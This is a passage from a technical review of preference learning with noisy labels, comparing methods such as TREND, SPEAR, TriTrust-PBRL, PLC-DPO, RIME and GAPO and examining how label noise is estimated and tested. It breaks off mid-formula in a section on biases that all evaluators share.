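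Huang and colleagues also replaced the scripted teacher with Gemini 1.5 Flash, a model that can interpret images. On Drawer Open, 36% of its labels were wrong, but TREND still succeeded about 90% of the time. A method without filtering succeeded 20% of the time with no demonstrations and 40% with one. On the other two tasks, up to half of the labels were wrong, and TREND also performed poorly.

### Newer methods: better questions and known teachers

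A learner can also avoid bad labels by not asking for them. In *SPEAR*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) use a vision-language model as the teacher and allow it to decline when it can't tell two clips apart. They found that it declines less often and answers more accurately when the clips look clearly different. SPEAR therefore trains a small network to predict the probability that the teacher will answer, and chooses which pairs to ask about by multiplying this probability by the expected information from the answer.

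SPEAR also uses a form of warm start. The vision-language model writes a rough reward function from a description of the task, such as a reward for moving the gripper closer to the handle. The robot trains on this reward until progress stalls, then switches to the one learned from comparisons. On six robot-arm tasks, SPEAR averaged 88% success, compared with 65% for the best earlier method with a vision-language model as teacher and 50% for PEBBLE. It also learned three tasks on a real robot. Wu and colleagues didn't compare SPEAR with RIME or TREND, and part of its lead comes from the written reward rather than from better labels.

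If the program knows who gave each label, it can judge the teachers instead of the labels. TriTrust-PBRL, from Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026), in *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, gives each teacher $k$ a trust value $\alpha_k$ and models the probability that this teacher prefers A as

$$\sigma\big(\alpha_k\,[R(A) - R(B)]\big).$$

Hosseini and colleagues use B-Pref's stochastic teacher but give each person a separate trust value, $\beta$, which may be negative. It rises for teachers who agree with the learned reward, shrinks towards zero for those who answer at random, and becomes negative for those who consistently prefer the worse clip, so that their labels are interpreted in reverse. They report better policies than PEBBLE and RIME on four simulated control tasks with several teachers.

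The labels alone aren't enough to identify the contrary teachers, because the model has the same symmetry as the mixture likelihood with an unrestricted flip rate. TriTrust-PBRL breaks the symmetry by starting with a reward of zero and equal trust for every teacher, so that the first training steps follow the majority. In 200 simulated runs with three reliable teachers and one contrary one, it always found the correct reward. When Hosseini and colleagues started from a large random reward instead, it found the correct reward in only 36% of runs. With one reliable teacher and three contrary ones, starting from zero led to the wrong reward every time.

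## Can a wrong label be told from a close call?

Most of the filters described so far treat a label as suspect when it contradicts the model, an outside judge or the other annotators. Such a label may be a mistake, but it may also be the annotator's honest preference on a close call. We can't tell which from one pair on its own, however many labels it has.

FA-DPO ran into this problem with a 74% split. Likewise, if 70% of the labels on a pair favor A, perhaps 70% of evaluators honestly prefer A and nobody makes a mistake, or perhaps 90% honestly prefer A and a quarter of the labels are flipped (0.25 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.70). A million votes would pin down the 70% but not its cause, and other combinations fit equally well:

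| Flip rate | Honest preference for A | True margin | Share of the votes for B that are errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70% | 0.85 | 0% |
| 10% | 75% | 1.10 | 25% |
| 20% | 83% | 1.61 | 56% |
| 25% | 90% | 2.20 | 75% |
| 30% | 100% | no limit | 100% |

Out of every 100 votes, the 30 for B may all be mistakes, or none of them may be. A is the better answer in every row, so a developer who only wants to know the winner can ignore how many are mistakes. That number matters for estimating the margin and deciding whether to keep those 30 votes.

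### Assumptions that would break the tie

If labels are equally likely to be flipped on every pair, we can estimate the flip rate from other pairs. If evaluators agree 97% of the time on some easy comparison, the flip rate is at most 3%. The honest preference on the 70–30 pair is then at most about 71%, so that pair must be a close call. This reasoning fails if evaluators are accurate on easy pairs and careless on long ones.

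Even a known flip rate doesn't identify the individual mistakes. With 30% of labels flipped, a label that contradicts a 99% preference has a 98% chance of being a flip. If it contradicts a 60% preference, the chance is only 39%. Liang and colleagues prove a related result for DPO. In the 60% case, a flipped label is certain to have a higher loss than a correct one only if the model's probabilities are within 4 percentage points of the best fit to the noisy data. They consider this requirement challenging for a model that is still training.

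Similar pairs can also help, if the true reward is smooth. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, the SelectiveRM paper, assumes that texts with similar embeddings have similar rewards. If a pair splits 70–30 while its close neighbors all split 90–10, labeling errors are the more likely explanation. But if the neighbors also split 70–30, their labels are as ambiguous as the pair's own. The assumption is also weak where accuracy matters most. Two answers about a tax rule can be identical except for one wrong figure, so their embeddings are close even though one answer is much worse.

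We could tell wrong labels from close calls if we knew how reliable the annotators were. Suppose a second group flips only 5% of its labels. If 90% of people prefer A, this group will choose A 86% of the time. If only 70% do, it will choose A 68% of the time. But reliability is hard to measure, because the usual check is to compare annotators with each other or with an expert, and careful people also disagree on close calls.

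### Asking the same person twice

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, work out how hard that check is. In their model, an annotator considers a share $\eta$ of the pairs carefully and picks at random on the rest. An annotator who picks at random on half the pairs flips a quarter of the labels, as in the example above.

Suppose an expert with typical tastes relabels some of the pairs. If the honest preference is 90%, the expert agrees with a fully careful annotator 82% of the time and with a half-careful one 66% of the time. If it is 70%, the rates are 58% and 54%, so telling the two annotators apart takes far more pairs. For three public datasets with many close calls, Liu and colleagues calculate that an expert would have to check 100 to 500 labels per annotator, even if the true preference probabilities were known.

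They propose giving annotators some pairs twice and checking whether they choose the same answer. This can separate the two cases that a single round of labels cannot:

| | Careful annotators, honest split of 70–30 | Half-careful annotators, honest split of 90–10 |
|---|---|---|
| Labels favoring A | 70% | 70% |
| Same choice again, if each person's taste is stable | 100% | 75% |
| Same choice again, if each person decides afresh | 58% | 58% |

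(The 75% follows their formula, in which someone who was careful the first time is careful again. If attention varies independently between the two occasions, it is 62.5%.)

The test works if a 70–30 split means that 70% of annotators reliably prefer A and 30% reliably prefer B. If instead each annotator is torn but leans towards A, careful annotators will contradict themselves as often as careless ones. The model partly allows for this by letting careful annotators change their minds at a fixed rate, but it uses the same rate for easy and close pairs.

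Evaluators can also report how confident they are. If they all say that their choice is only slightly better, the pair is probably a close call. If some strongly prefer A and others strongly prefer B, then either their tastes differ or one side has made a mistake. Confidence ratings can't distinguish these two cases, because people can be sure and wrong. Written reasons sometimes can, since "B gives the wrong tax rate" can be checked, while "A is too long" is a matter of taste.

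### What automatic noise estimates measure

Published estimates of label noise mostly lack this kind of information. The SelectiveRM paper used Cleanlab, an open-source tool for finding label errors, on five public datasets:

| Dataset | Who labeled it | Texts | Flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | People and models | 118,251 | 1.4% |
| HelpSteer | People | 28,264 | 3.6% |
| UltraFeedback | A model | 97,816 | 6.1% |
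| Anthropic helpful-harmless | People | 321,600 | 39.0% |
| Stanford Human Preferences | People | 355,456 | 47.8% |

Cleanlab looks for wrong labels using a classifier's predicted probabilities, without access to the right answers. The classifier should preferably not have trained on the example being checked. The threshold for each class is the average probability the classifier gives that class on examples with that label. If a text labeled "bad" has a probability of "good" above the threshold for "good", Cleanlab counts the label as a likely error.

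This rule can flag many labels that are not mistakes. Suppose evaluators call half the texts good 70% of the time and the other half 30% of the time, and nobody makes a mistake. A perfect classifier predicts these probabilities, and both thresholds are 58%. The rule then flags every minority label, which is 30% of the dataset.

Splitting comparisons into single texts adds to the problem, because a good answer that lost to a better one then looks mislabeled. The analysis apparently did this, since its 321,600 texts from Anthropic's dataset are exactly twice the dataset's 160,800 training pairs. If quality is spread evenly and the better answer always wins, the rule still flags 11% of texts, even with a classifier that is given each answer's exact rank.

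The three datasets with low figures rate answers individually, such as with a helpfulness score from 0 to 4, so they better suit a classifier that sees one text at a time. UltraFeedback's figure may also be low because a model scored the answers using similar criteria throughout, which would make its labels predictable even where they are wrong. The difference between 4% and 39% is therefore poor evidence that Anthropic's annotators made ten times as many mistakes. SelectiveRM still uses the flagged share to decide how much data to ignore, so it would leave out about two in five texts from Anthropic's dataset.

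### Where "20–40% noise" comes from

Papers on robust preference learning often state that 20 to 40% of preference labels are noisy. A main source is *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* (Gao, Alon and Metzler, 2024), which collected figures from earlier work. It defines noise as disagreement with a reference, such as the preferences of domain experts.

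| Who chose | What they compared | Reported noise |
|---|---|---|
| People | Answers to MT-Bench, a set of test questions | 19–37% |
| AI judges | Chatbot answers and summaries | 15% to about 41% |
| Reward models | Chatbot answers and summaries | 21–37% |

The figures for people come from the 2023 paper that introduced MT-Bench. Two human judges agreed on 81% of comparisons without ties and 63% with ties included, so they disagreed on 19% and 37%. A disagreement does not show that either judge was wrong. Even if every disagreement without ties came from an independent mistake, each judge would have an error rate of only about 11%, because a mistake by either one can cause a disagreement.

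The other figures measure how often a model's choice differs from the reference, usually a human label. Even a perfect reward model would differ from 30% of honest labels on pairs where labelers split 70–30. None of these figures measures how many labels in a training dataset are wrong.

Repetition has made the evidence look broader than it is. Liang and colleagues cite Gao and colleagues and six other papers for the 20–40% range, but all six appear in Gao and colleagues' table. Liu and colleagues write that noise exceeds 20% in many datasets and cite four of the same papers, all four of which supplied figures for reward models. These citations don't establish that error rates are that high, though in some datasets they may well be.

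### Why annotators disagree

Reading the pairs is a better way to find out what disagreement means. Zhang and colleagues did this for MultiPref, which has four annotators per pair, and HelpSteer2, which has three to five. They counted a pair as diverging if annotators preferred different answers, unless all of them reported ties or slight preferences. In MultiPref, 39% of pairs diverged, and in HelpSteer2, 24% did. Annotators had strong preferences on both sides in 11% of all MultiPref pairs and 15% of all HelpSteer2 pairs.

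These rates can occur without many mistakes. If each of four annotators honestly prefers A with probability 90%, they will disagree on 34% of pairs.

The researchers then sorted diverging pairs by the likely cause. A pair could have several causes, and the table leaves out disputes over refusals.

| Likely cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length or level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Formatting | 20% | 32% |
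| Unclear request | 20% | 22% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Technical level | 10% | 10% |
| Errors in an answer | 14% | 24% |

One unclear request was "Pretend you are a postgresql server" (PostgreSQL is a database program). One answer described a robust, scalable server in the first person, and the other displayed a command prompt. Both answers reflect reasonable readings of the request.

The last row is the closest to a count of labeling mistakes, because an annotator may have missed an error in one of the answers. It covers 5 to 6% of all pairs in each dataset. This count may include annotators who noticed the error but thought it minor, and it leaves out mistakes that every annotator made, since those don't show up as disagreement.

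The evidence only partly supports Zhang and colleagues' conclusion that most disagreement reflects individual preferences rather than annotator error. They inferred the causes of disagreement from the texts, and none of their categories covers misclicks or inattention. Almost any two answers differ in length or format, so a reader looking for a sensible reason to disagree will usually find one. The samples were also small, with 100 pairs per dataset to develop the categories and 50 more to check them. Applying the same categories to pairs on which annotators agreed would show whether these differences are more common when annotators disagree.

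### Close calls carry information

A label that favors the worse answer can still be useful, because how often such labels occur depends on the margin between the two answers. With 1,000 labels on a pair that splits 70–30 with no labels flipped, the standard error of the estimated margin is 0.07. If the same split comes from a 90–10 preference with a quarter of the labels flipped, the standard error is 0.32, even when the flip rate is known. Reducing it to 0.07 would take about 22 times as many labels.

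*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* tests close calls on a large scale. It used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the true reward, scored 600 answers to each of 1,000 prompts, and drew 300,000 labels from Bradley–Terry probabilities. By the definition behind the 20–40% figure, 33.6% of those labels are noise, although all of them were sampled from the model that training assumes.

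The researchers trained small reward models on 600 to 300,000 of these comparisons. Each model then chose the best of up to 8,192 answers to new prompts, and the large model scored the choices. With noiseless labels, the highest score each small model reached grew roughly as $\sqrt{\log M}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons. For the two smaller model sizes, this curve explained about 99% of the variation with noiseless labels and still explained 95% and 96% with Bradley–Terry labels.

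So adding honest but split labels kept improving the reward models, and along a curve of the same shape. But a curve can have the same shape and lie lower, so close calls could still do harm, and Gao and colleagues found that they do. They compared random flips with Bradley–Terry choices, adjusted so that both contradicted the true reward equally often, and the two did similar harm to a 770-million-parameter language model. Close calls can therefore do as much harm as flips in a fixed amount of training, even though their labels contain more information about the margin.

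### PLC-DPO: a third class for uninformative pairs

The tie class in PLC-DPO, the method of Cho and colleagues, is for pairs that give little reason to prefer either answer. The method first standardizes each fitted margin as $z = (m-\mu)/s$, where $\mu$ and $s$ are running estimates of the average margin and its spread. It then divides the pair's weight among the three classes in proportion to

$$\pi_{\text{clean}}\,e^{z/\tau}, \qquad \pi_{\text{flip}}\,e^{-z/\tau}, \qquad \pi_{\text{tie}}\,e^{-|z|/\tau'}.$$

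The $\pi$ values are starting weights, and $\tau$ and $\tau'$ control how sharply the method responds to the margin. The clean part uses the ordinary DPO loss, and the flip part uses the loss for the reversed label. The tie part uses $\log(1+e^{|m|})$, which is the DPO loss for whichever label is opposite to the model's current ranking, so it pulls the margin towards zero.

PLC-DPO starts with plain DPO, introduces the correction gradually, and applies it more strongly when one class clearly dominates. Across the study's 57 comparisons with plain DPO, PLC-DPO's average win rate was 60.5%, the highest of any method.

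The tie class probably contributes little to this. Removing it lowered the smallest model's average win rate over four test sets from 59.0% to 57.6%, while removing the flip class lowered it to 51.6%. The 1.4-point drop from removing the tie class could be chance, because in a separate test with a larger model, changing only the random seed moved the win rate on one of these test sets by several points.

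PLC-DPO also has trouble recognizing ties. Cho and colleagues took a model trained on UltraFeedback and gave it pairs whose two answers had equal scores.

| Average weight | Ordinary pairs | Pairs with equal scores |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.789 | 0.711 |
| Flip | 0.127 | 0.194 |
| Tie | 0.084 | 0.094 |

The flip weight rose by 0.067 and the tie weight by only 0.010, so the method treated the ties more like flips. Standardization is one likely reason. Once training has raised the average margin above zero, a pair with a margin of zero is below average and has a negative $z$. If the margins had an average of 1 and a spread of 1, PLC-DPO with equal starting weights and $\tau = \tau' = 1$ would give such a pair a flip weight of 79%.

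On MultiPref, the tie weight followed human judgments only weakly. It averaged 0.081 on unanimous pairs, 0.090 on divided ones and 0.100 on pairs that most annotators called a tie. When Cho and colleagues replaced 30% of the training pairs with ties, PLC-DPO still won 68.5% of comparisons with DPO trained on the same data. These results support their description of the class weights as signals for training, not as an audit of the labels.

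A small fitted margin is also a poor sign that people disagree. Zhang and colleagues found that standard reward models gave similar margins to pairs on which annotators disagreed and pairs on which they agreed, even when trained on every individual label. They therefore trained a model to predict a distribution of rewards for each answer, so that it could learn how much opinions of that answer vary. Its chance of ranking a random disputed pair as more divisive than a random agreed one was 0.16 higher than that of ordinary reward models.

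### What deleting the minority loses

Deleting the 30 minority votes from a 70–30 split leaves 70 unanimous votes, which exaggerate the margin without limit, whatever caused the split. If the pair is a close call, the developer has thrown away 30 genuine votes. If a quarter of the labels were flipped, about 22 or 23 of the deleted votes were errors and the other 7 or 8 were right, while 2 or 3 of the 70 votes left are still errors.

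Majority voting has the same effect on a smaller scale, since it turns a 3–1 vote into a single label for the winner. Zhang and colleagues note that majority voting is standard practice when training reward models, and that the original public release of HelpSteer2 left out samples with high disagreement. Noise estimates based on that release will therefore understate how much the annotators disagreed.

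If the minority has different needs, deleting their labels removes the evidence of those needs. Suppose 30% of users want brief answers and the rest want detailed ones. A model trained only on the majority's labels will write detailed answers for everyone, and its developers can no longer use the data to learn when a brief answer would be better.

Forcing a single winner also affects how developers evaluate models. Zhang and colleagues found that language models acting as judges consistently pick a winner even when people disagree. This can penalize a model for asking what an unclear request means, or for refusing a request that only some people consider unsafe. They propose using predicted disagreement to find such prompts and remove them from the benchmark. This avoids scoring a model on questions with no agreed answer, and the individual votes can stay in the training data.

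## Do results on artificially flipped labels carry over to real errors?

Nobody can say for certain which labels in a real dataset are wrong, so researchers usually introduce errors themselves. They take a public dataset, treat its labels as correct, reverse some at random, and measure how much each method's performance drops. Most of the evidence for robust methods comes from tests like this, and researchers disagree about whether the results apply to real mistakes.

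### What artificial flips control and what they hide

Random flips are useful because the researcher knows exactly which labels changed, can raise the flip rate in steps, and can give every method the same errors. If a method does well on unaltered data, it may have corrected mistakes or may just suit the training setup. With artificial flips, the researcher can at least check whether its lead over other methods grows as the errors increase.

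The labels that researchers treat as correct contain errors of their own. Suppose 100 of 1,000 labels are already wrong, and a researcher reverses 200 at random. About 20 of the reversals correct wrong labels, while the other 180 make correct ones wrong, so 260 labels are now wrong. A perfect detector would flag those 260. The researcher, who knows only about the 200 reversals, would conclude that 31% of the detector's flags were false alarms and that it had missed 10% of the reversals.

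Errors in the test labels also narrow the measured gaps between methods. If 10% of the labels are wrong, a model that ranks every pair correctly scores 90% and one that ranks 80% correctly scores 74%, so a real lead of 20 points is measured as 16.

The bigger problem is that the added errors usually match what the method assumes. The rDPO correction is exact on average for random flips at a known rate $\varepsilon$. Testing it with random flips and the correct $\varepsilon$ shows whether it works with limited data and a real optimizer, but not whether people make mistakes that way. Tests with structured errors have the same limitation if the structure matches the method's assumptions. In the FA-DPO experiments, for example, the flips followed a rule of nearly the same form as the one FA-DPO learns.

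Random flips are easy for a filter to catch because many of them fall on pairs where one option is clearly better, so the wrong label stands out. If people make most of their mistakes on pairs that are close in quality, a filter will find far fewer of those mistakes.

### Three kinds of noise with similar effects

Gao and colleagues provide the best evidence that the type of error matters little. They used an 11-billion-parameter reward model as the true reward and had it label pairs of answers from a much smaller model, which either summarized Reddit posts or continued a dialogue. Then they corrupted the labels in one of three ways:

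- Random noise reversed labels at a fixed rate.
- Stochastic noise drew each label from Bradley–Terry probabilities, so most errors fell on close calls.
- Gaussian noise added a random amount to each answer's reward before comparing them, to imitate an inaccurate reward model.

They tuned each kind to produce the same share of wrong labels, from 5% to 50%, and trained the smaller model with ordinary DPO five to ten times per setting.

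The three kinds of noise did about the same harm at equal rates. Each additional 10 percentage points of noise lowered the win rate against the starting model by less than 10 points when the noise rate was below 30%, but could lower it by 20 to 30 points when the rate was above 40%. Training still helped when 45% of the labels were wrong, and did harm only at 50%, where the labels carry no information.

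The paper's abstract gives only the steep figure, that 10 more points of noise can lower the win rate by 30 points, and omits the condition under which it holds. Without that condition, the figure greatly overstates what a developer would gain by reducing errors from 20% to 10%.

The voting calculation predicts a curve of this shape for random flips. By that calculation, 10,000 labels are worth about 6,400 correct ones when 10% are flipped, 3,600 at 20%, 1,600 at 30%, 400 at 40% and none at 50%. With plenty of data, the losses at low flip rates hardly matter, but going from 40% to 50% removes all the remaining information.

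However, the three kinds of noise are similar. In all of them, the better answer is still more likely to win each comparison, and nothing but the margin affects the chance of an error. None of them would lead a model to learn a wrong rule, such as preferring long answers. The win rate may also obscure some differences, because it counts a narrow win the same as a large one. Errors on close comparisons reduce average reward only slightly but can still lower the win rate.

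The type of error did matter when Gao and colleagues tried to correct for it. They dropped the close calls, keeping only pairs in which the true reward gave one answer at least an 80% chance of winning, which corresponds to a reward difference of about 1.4. This removed more than half the data but consistently improved results with stochastic and Gaussian noise, where most errors were on close calls. It didn't help with random flips, because the remaining pairs had the same share of wrong labels as before. So even if two kinds of error do equal harm to ordinary DPO, a correction that works for one may fail for the other. A developer would also have to identify the close calls without knowing the true reward.

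### Errors that depend on what the teacher sees

Li and colleagues argue that the type of error matters. They tested RIME, the robot-control filter that accepts labels unless they conflict with its reward model's predictions, with simulated teachers whose mistakes depend on the clips they compare.

| Type of error | Labels the teacher gets wrong |
|---|---|
| Similar clips | Pairs whose recorded states and actions are close together |
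| Different force or motion | Pairs that differ most in joint torque or in the movement of the robot's gripper |
| Small fitted margin | Pairs to which the reward model gives nearly equal rewards |
| Hybrid | Pairs chosen by fitted margin together with one of the other features |
| Adversarial | Pairs on which the reward model already leans towards the wrong answer |

The team measured similarity directly in some runs and first compressed the clips with a neural network in others. They used three locomotion tasks and three robot-arm tasks, flipped 10 to 40% of the labels, and averaged results over five runs. The table shows RIME's final returns at an error rate of 30%. The hybrid row combines direct similarity with the fitted margin.

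| Type of error | Walker | Cheetah | Quadruped | Button Press | Sweep Into | Hammer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 363 | 473 | 313 | 2,782 | 1,718 | 2,391 |
| Similar clips | 517 | 381 | 214 | 1,306 | 197 | 851 |
| Different force or motion | 625 | 440 | 216 | 3,477 | 3,897 | 1,477 |
| Small fitted margin | 498 | 182 | 195 | 865 | 1,618 | 860 |
| Hybrid | 369 | 295 | 156 | 1,124 | 385 | 821 |
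| Adversarial | 550 | 408 | 85 | 714 | 87 | 814 |

Across all tasks, error types and error rates, RIME earned lower returns with structured errors than with uniform ones in 114 of 156 comparisons. Walker was the exception, with lower returns in only 11 of 32. Errors on clips with very different forces or motions were often easier for RIME to handle than uniform ones. Li and colleagues suspect that RIME detects these errors because they all share an obvious feature.

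RIME has difficulty catching wrong labels when the reward model gives two clips nearly equal rewards. If the rewards are equal, a reversed label has a loss of 0.69. RIME accepts labels whose loss is below a threshold, and in its original tests that threshold settled above 0.69, so it would accept these errors.

These simulated teachers make more errors than a confused person would, though. The small-margin teacher reverses every label among the pairs it selects, while a person who can't tell two clips apart would guess and be right half the time. The margin is also only the reward model's estimate, and early in training the model may give equal rewards to two clips that anyone could tell apart.

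### Did methods without a filter do better?

Li and colleagues also report that methods with no filter can outperform RIME in most settings. They compared RIME with PEBBLE, which it extends, and with two other extensions of PEBBLE, SURF and RUNE. They state that RIME failed to come first in 94% of cases on Cheetah, 63% on Walker and 56% on Quadruped, but the final returns printed in the paper give 81%, 50% and 28%.

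Coming first of four methods is also a demanding standard. Against PEBBLE alone, RIME had the higher final return in 54 of 84 locomotion comparisons with structured errors (64%), about the same share as with uniform errors (8 of 12). On the robot-arm tasks, RIME came first of the four methods in 33 of 48 comparisons with structured errors. Structured errors hurt RIME's results a good deal, but they didn't usually make it worse than PEBBLE.

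Cheetah is the main exception. PEBBLE beat RIME there in 18 of 28 comparisons with structured errors. With 40% hybrid errors, PEBBLE's return was 280 and RIME's was almost zero.

Many of the smaller gaps could be due to chance. On Walker, the standard deviation of returns between runs was often about 150, so the difference between two five-run averages has a standard error of about 95. Results also differ between research groups. With 1,000 labels and 30% uniform errors on Walker, the original RIME paper reported a return of 741 for RIME and 431 for PEBBLE. With the same number of labels and error rate, Li and colleagues got 363 for RIME and 535 for PEBBLE. The largest effects are more trustworthy. On Button Press, for example, the drop from 2,782 with uniform errors to 865 with small-margin errors is more than five standard errors.

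If a developer knows which pairs cause mistakes, a simpler method can beat RIME's general-purpose filter. On Walker with errors on similar clips, Li and colleagues dropped a share of the pairs equal to the true error rate, starting with the most similar, and consistently beat standard RIME.

### Mistakes by a vision-language model

Li and colleagues also replaced the simulated teacher with three sizes of Qwen2.5-VL, a model that can interpret images. They measured how often its labels were wrong, then trained again with the same share of uniform errors. In CartPole, the task is to balance a pole on a cart, and returns closer to zero are better. In Soccer, a robot arm has to move a ball into a goal.

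| Teacher's parameters | CartPole: wrong labels | Return | Return, uniform errors | Soccer: wrong labels | Return | Return, uniform errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 46% | −201 | −2,237 | 46% | 5 | 67 |
| 32 billion | 7% | −158 | −22 | 36% | 301 | 362 |
| 72 billion | 0.8% | −46 | −23 | 30% | 85 | 3 |

With the smallest model on CartPole, real errors did far less harm than uniform ones. By the voting calculation, uniform errors at the same rate would require about 140 times as many labels. Li and colleagues explain that most of the wrong labels were on pairs of similar images, such as two with the pole leaning at nearly the same angle, so the learned reward was still right about most situations.

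The 32-billion-parameter model's real errors instead did more harm than uniform ones. That may be chance, because the larger models had only one run each. Every run on Soccer failed, so the differences there mean little. Still, the CartPole result suggests that random flips can overstate the harm from real errors as well as understate it.

### Length-dependent flips in language data

*Learning Where It Matters*, which introduced GAPO and its lower weights for brittle pairs, compares random and structured flips on language data. The researchers trained 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia models on Anthropic's dialogue data after flipping some labels either at random or in favor of shorter answers. The table shows how often each model ranked test pairs correctly.

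| Labels flipped | Random: DPO | Dr. DPO | GAPO | By length: DPO | Dr. DPO | GAPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 63.3% | 66.2% | 66.8% | 63.3% | 66.2% | 66.8% |
| 10% | 62.3% | 65.4% | 65.6% | 51.7% | 62.1% | 63.3% |
| 20% | 62.9% | 64.2% | 64.9% | 54.3% | 49.2% | 58.3% |
| 30% | 58.5% | 62.7% | 62.8% | 54.3% | 48.3% | 56.6% |
| 40% | 57.0% | 58.8% | 59.8% | 52.0% | 44.9% | 52.0% |

Length-dependent flips harmed every method more than random flips did at every flip rate. For DPO, flipping 10% of labels in this way lowered accuracy more than flipping 40% at random.

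Length-dependent flips also changed which method did better. Dr. DPO beat DPO at every rate of random flips, but did 5 to 7 points worse than DPO when 20% or more of the labels had length-dependent flips. This probably happened for the same reason that Dr. DPO failed against targeted flips. Once the model has learned to prefer shorter answers, the flipped pairs match its preferences and gain influence.

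GAPO scored highest at every rate of both kinds of flips, except for a tie with DPO at 40% length-dependent flips. But it was already ahead with no added flips. Its score fell by 7.0 points between 0 and 40% random flips, and DPO's fell by 6.3. In a separate test on a Mistral model, 20% random flips lowered GAPO's length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 35.7% to 27.8% and SimPO's from 32.1% to 25.1%, so GAPO again lost slightly more. With length-dependent flips in the first test, GAPO lost far less than DPO at a rate of 10% (3.5 points against 11.6) and slightly less at 20%, but more at 30% and 40%. GAPO seems to be a better training method in these settings with or without the flips, but that doesn't make it more robust to them.

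### Why shifted ratings did little harm

An error rate can also mislead when it counts different things for different kinds of error. In *Beyond Binary Preferences*, Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained reward models on ratings with seven levels, from −3 (the first answer is much worse) to +3 (it is much better). Their method learns thresholds that divide the fitted margin into seven ranges, one for each level. They changed some of the ratings in HelpSteer2, either by shifting a rating up or down one level with equal probability or by replacing it with a random draw from all seven levels.

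| Ratings changed | Accuracy after shifts | Preferences reversed by shifts | Accuracy after random replacement | Preferences reversed by replacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 84.3% | 0% | 84.3% | 0% |
| 25% | 82.8% | 0% | 80.4% | 11% |
| 50% | 82.9% | 0% | 75.7% | 21% |
| 75% | 80.8% | 0% | 72.2% | 32% |
| 100% | 84.6% | 0% | 53.2% | 43% |

(Accuracy is the average on RewardBench. The shares of reversed preferences follow from the definitions of the two changes and leave out ties.)

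Shifting every rating by one level did no measurable harm. Afsharrad and colleagues think this is because the learned thresholds absorb systematic biases in the ratings. But the shifts go up as often as down, so there is no consistent bias to absorb. The simpler explanation is that a one-level shift can't reverse a preference. A rating of +1 becomes 0 or +2, which weakens or strengthens the preference for the first answer but never favors the second. A random replacement, by contrast, favors the wrong answer three times in seven.

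The thresholds may still help, but the noise tests did not include a reward model without them. A plain Bradley–Terry model might have performed equally well under the same shifts. A more demanding test would move every rating in the same direction, for example toward the second response, so that slight preferences for the first response became ties and ties became preferences for the second.

### Comparing people's labels with a task reward

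In simulated tasks, researchers can compare human choices with the task's own reward. Ibarz and colleagues did this in 2018 with nine Atari games, using each game's score as the true reward. Contractors with no background in reinforcement learning compared clips of about 1.7 seconds and were told to judge only what they could see happen. Each training run used up to 6,800 labels, and the observed mistake rate was 5 to 10%.

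That rate is low partly because the task was easy to judge. Points in an Atari game usually come from visible events. Annotators could also call two clips equal or say that they couldn't compare them, and the program discarded the pairs they couldn't compare. Most tests with artificial flips don't let their teachers skip a pair, so the teachers answer even when a person would decline.

The results for robot hands are very different. *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026) reports that human labels contradict the task reward 55% and 60% of the time in two datasets from Adroit, a set of simulated tasks for a robot hand. Guessing would produce a rate of about 50%, so inattention can't explain a higher rate, although 55% could be chance in a small dataset. If the excess is real, the people were judging by something that the reward either doesn't measure or scores in the opposite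 direction.

When the labels and the reward disagree, either could be wrong. In the Adroit pen task, the hand has to turn a pen to a target position. The reward may depend on small differences in angle that nobody can see in a short clip, in which case many labels are wrong. But people may also prefer a steady grip that is about to succeed over a lucky movement that briefly brings the pen closer to its target. Their labels would then contradict the reward for that clip but still be useful for learning the task. In the crystal study, agreement among the experts suggested that the standard score was incomplete, so it would help to check whether people agree with each other about the pen clips too.

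The paper's method still performed well with these labels, scoring 70.2 and 89.0 on the two pen datasets, while the weakest method scored 4.5 and 14.4. High scores on the task reward may not mean that the labels were better than their error rate suggests, because learning from a fixed set of good recordings can produce a good policy even with a wrong reward. This effect is called the survival instinct, and the paper's main tests use other tasks to avoid it. A run with the human labels shuffled would show how much the labels contributed.

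The same paper tests robustness in the usual way, by flipping up to 20% of a simulated teacher's labels in a walking-robot task. Its method's performance declined gradually and stayed above that of the other methods. This is good evidence about random flips at a moderate rate, but almost no evidence about labels that contradict the reward more than half the time.

### What a fair test needs

A fair test needs real mistakes and a way to identify them that doesn't rely on the method being tested. In one design, several careful annotators, given enough time and the tools to check facts, would relabel pairs that ordinary annotators have already labeled. Pairs on which the careful annotators disagree are close calls, and the researchers would score them separately. If 10% of the original labels on 2,000 clear pairs are wrong, the test has about 200 real errors, which is enough to measure the share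 a detector finds to within about 7 percentage points.

The researchers could then train every method on three versions of the data: the careful labels, the original labels, and the careful labels with as many random flips as the original labels have errors. If the methods rank in the same order on the last two, random flips are a good substitute for real errors on that task. If they don't, the comparison shows which methods depended on the flips being random.

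When relabeling is too expensive, simulated errors should at least include patterns that the method doesn't assume. Dr. DPO's lead over DPO, for example, became a deficit when the flips depended on length. Researchers should make each pattern reverse the same share of preferences, and should let a confused teacher guess instead of always choosing wrongly. They should choose each method's settings without the clean labels, since a developer won't have them. They should also report how far each method falls below its own result on clean data.

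Relabeling by careful annotators won't reveal any bias they share with ordinary ones. Tasks with checkable answers, such as math problems or code that has to pass tests, avoid this problem, but they cover only part of what developers use preference data for. Evaluators may also make different mistakes on a proof than on a question of tact.

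## Why these methods do not correct errors that evaluators share

If every evaluator gives longer answers the same undeserved bonus, relabeling won't reveal the error. Robust methods can't correct it from the labels alone either, which can be proved in a few lines.

### Biased labels fit an unbiased reward

Let $r$ be the true reward and $b$ a bias that all evaluators share, such as a bonus for length or flattery. They judge each output by $r + b$, so they prefer A with probability

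$$\sigma\big([r(A)+b(A)] - [r(B)+b(B)]\big).$$

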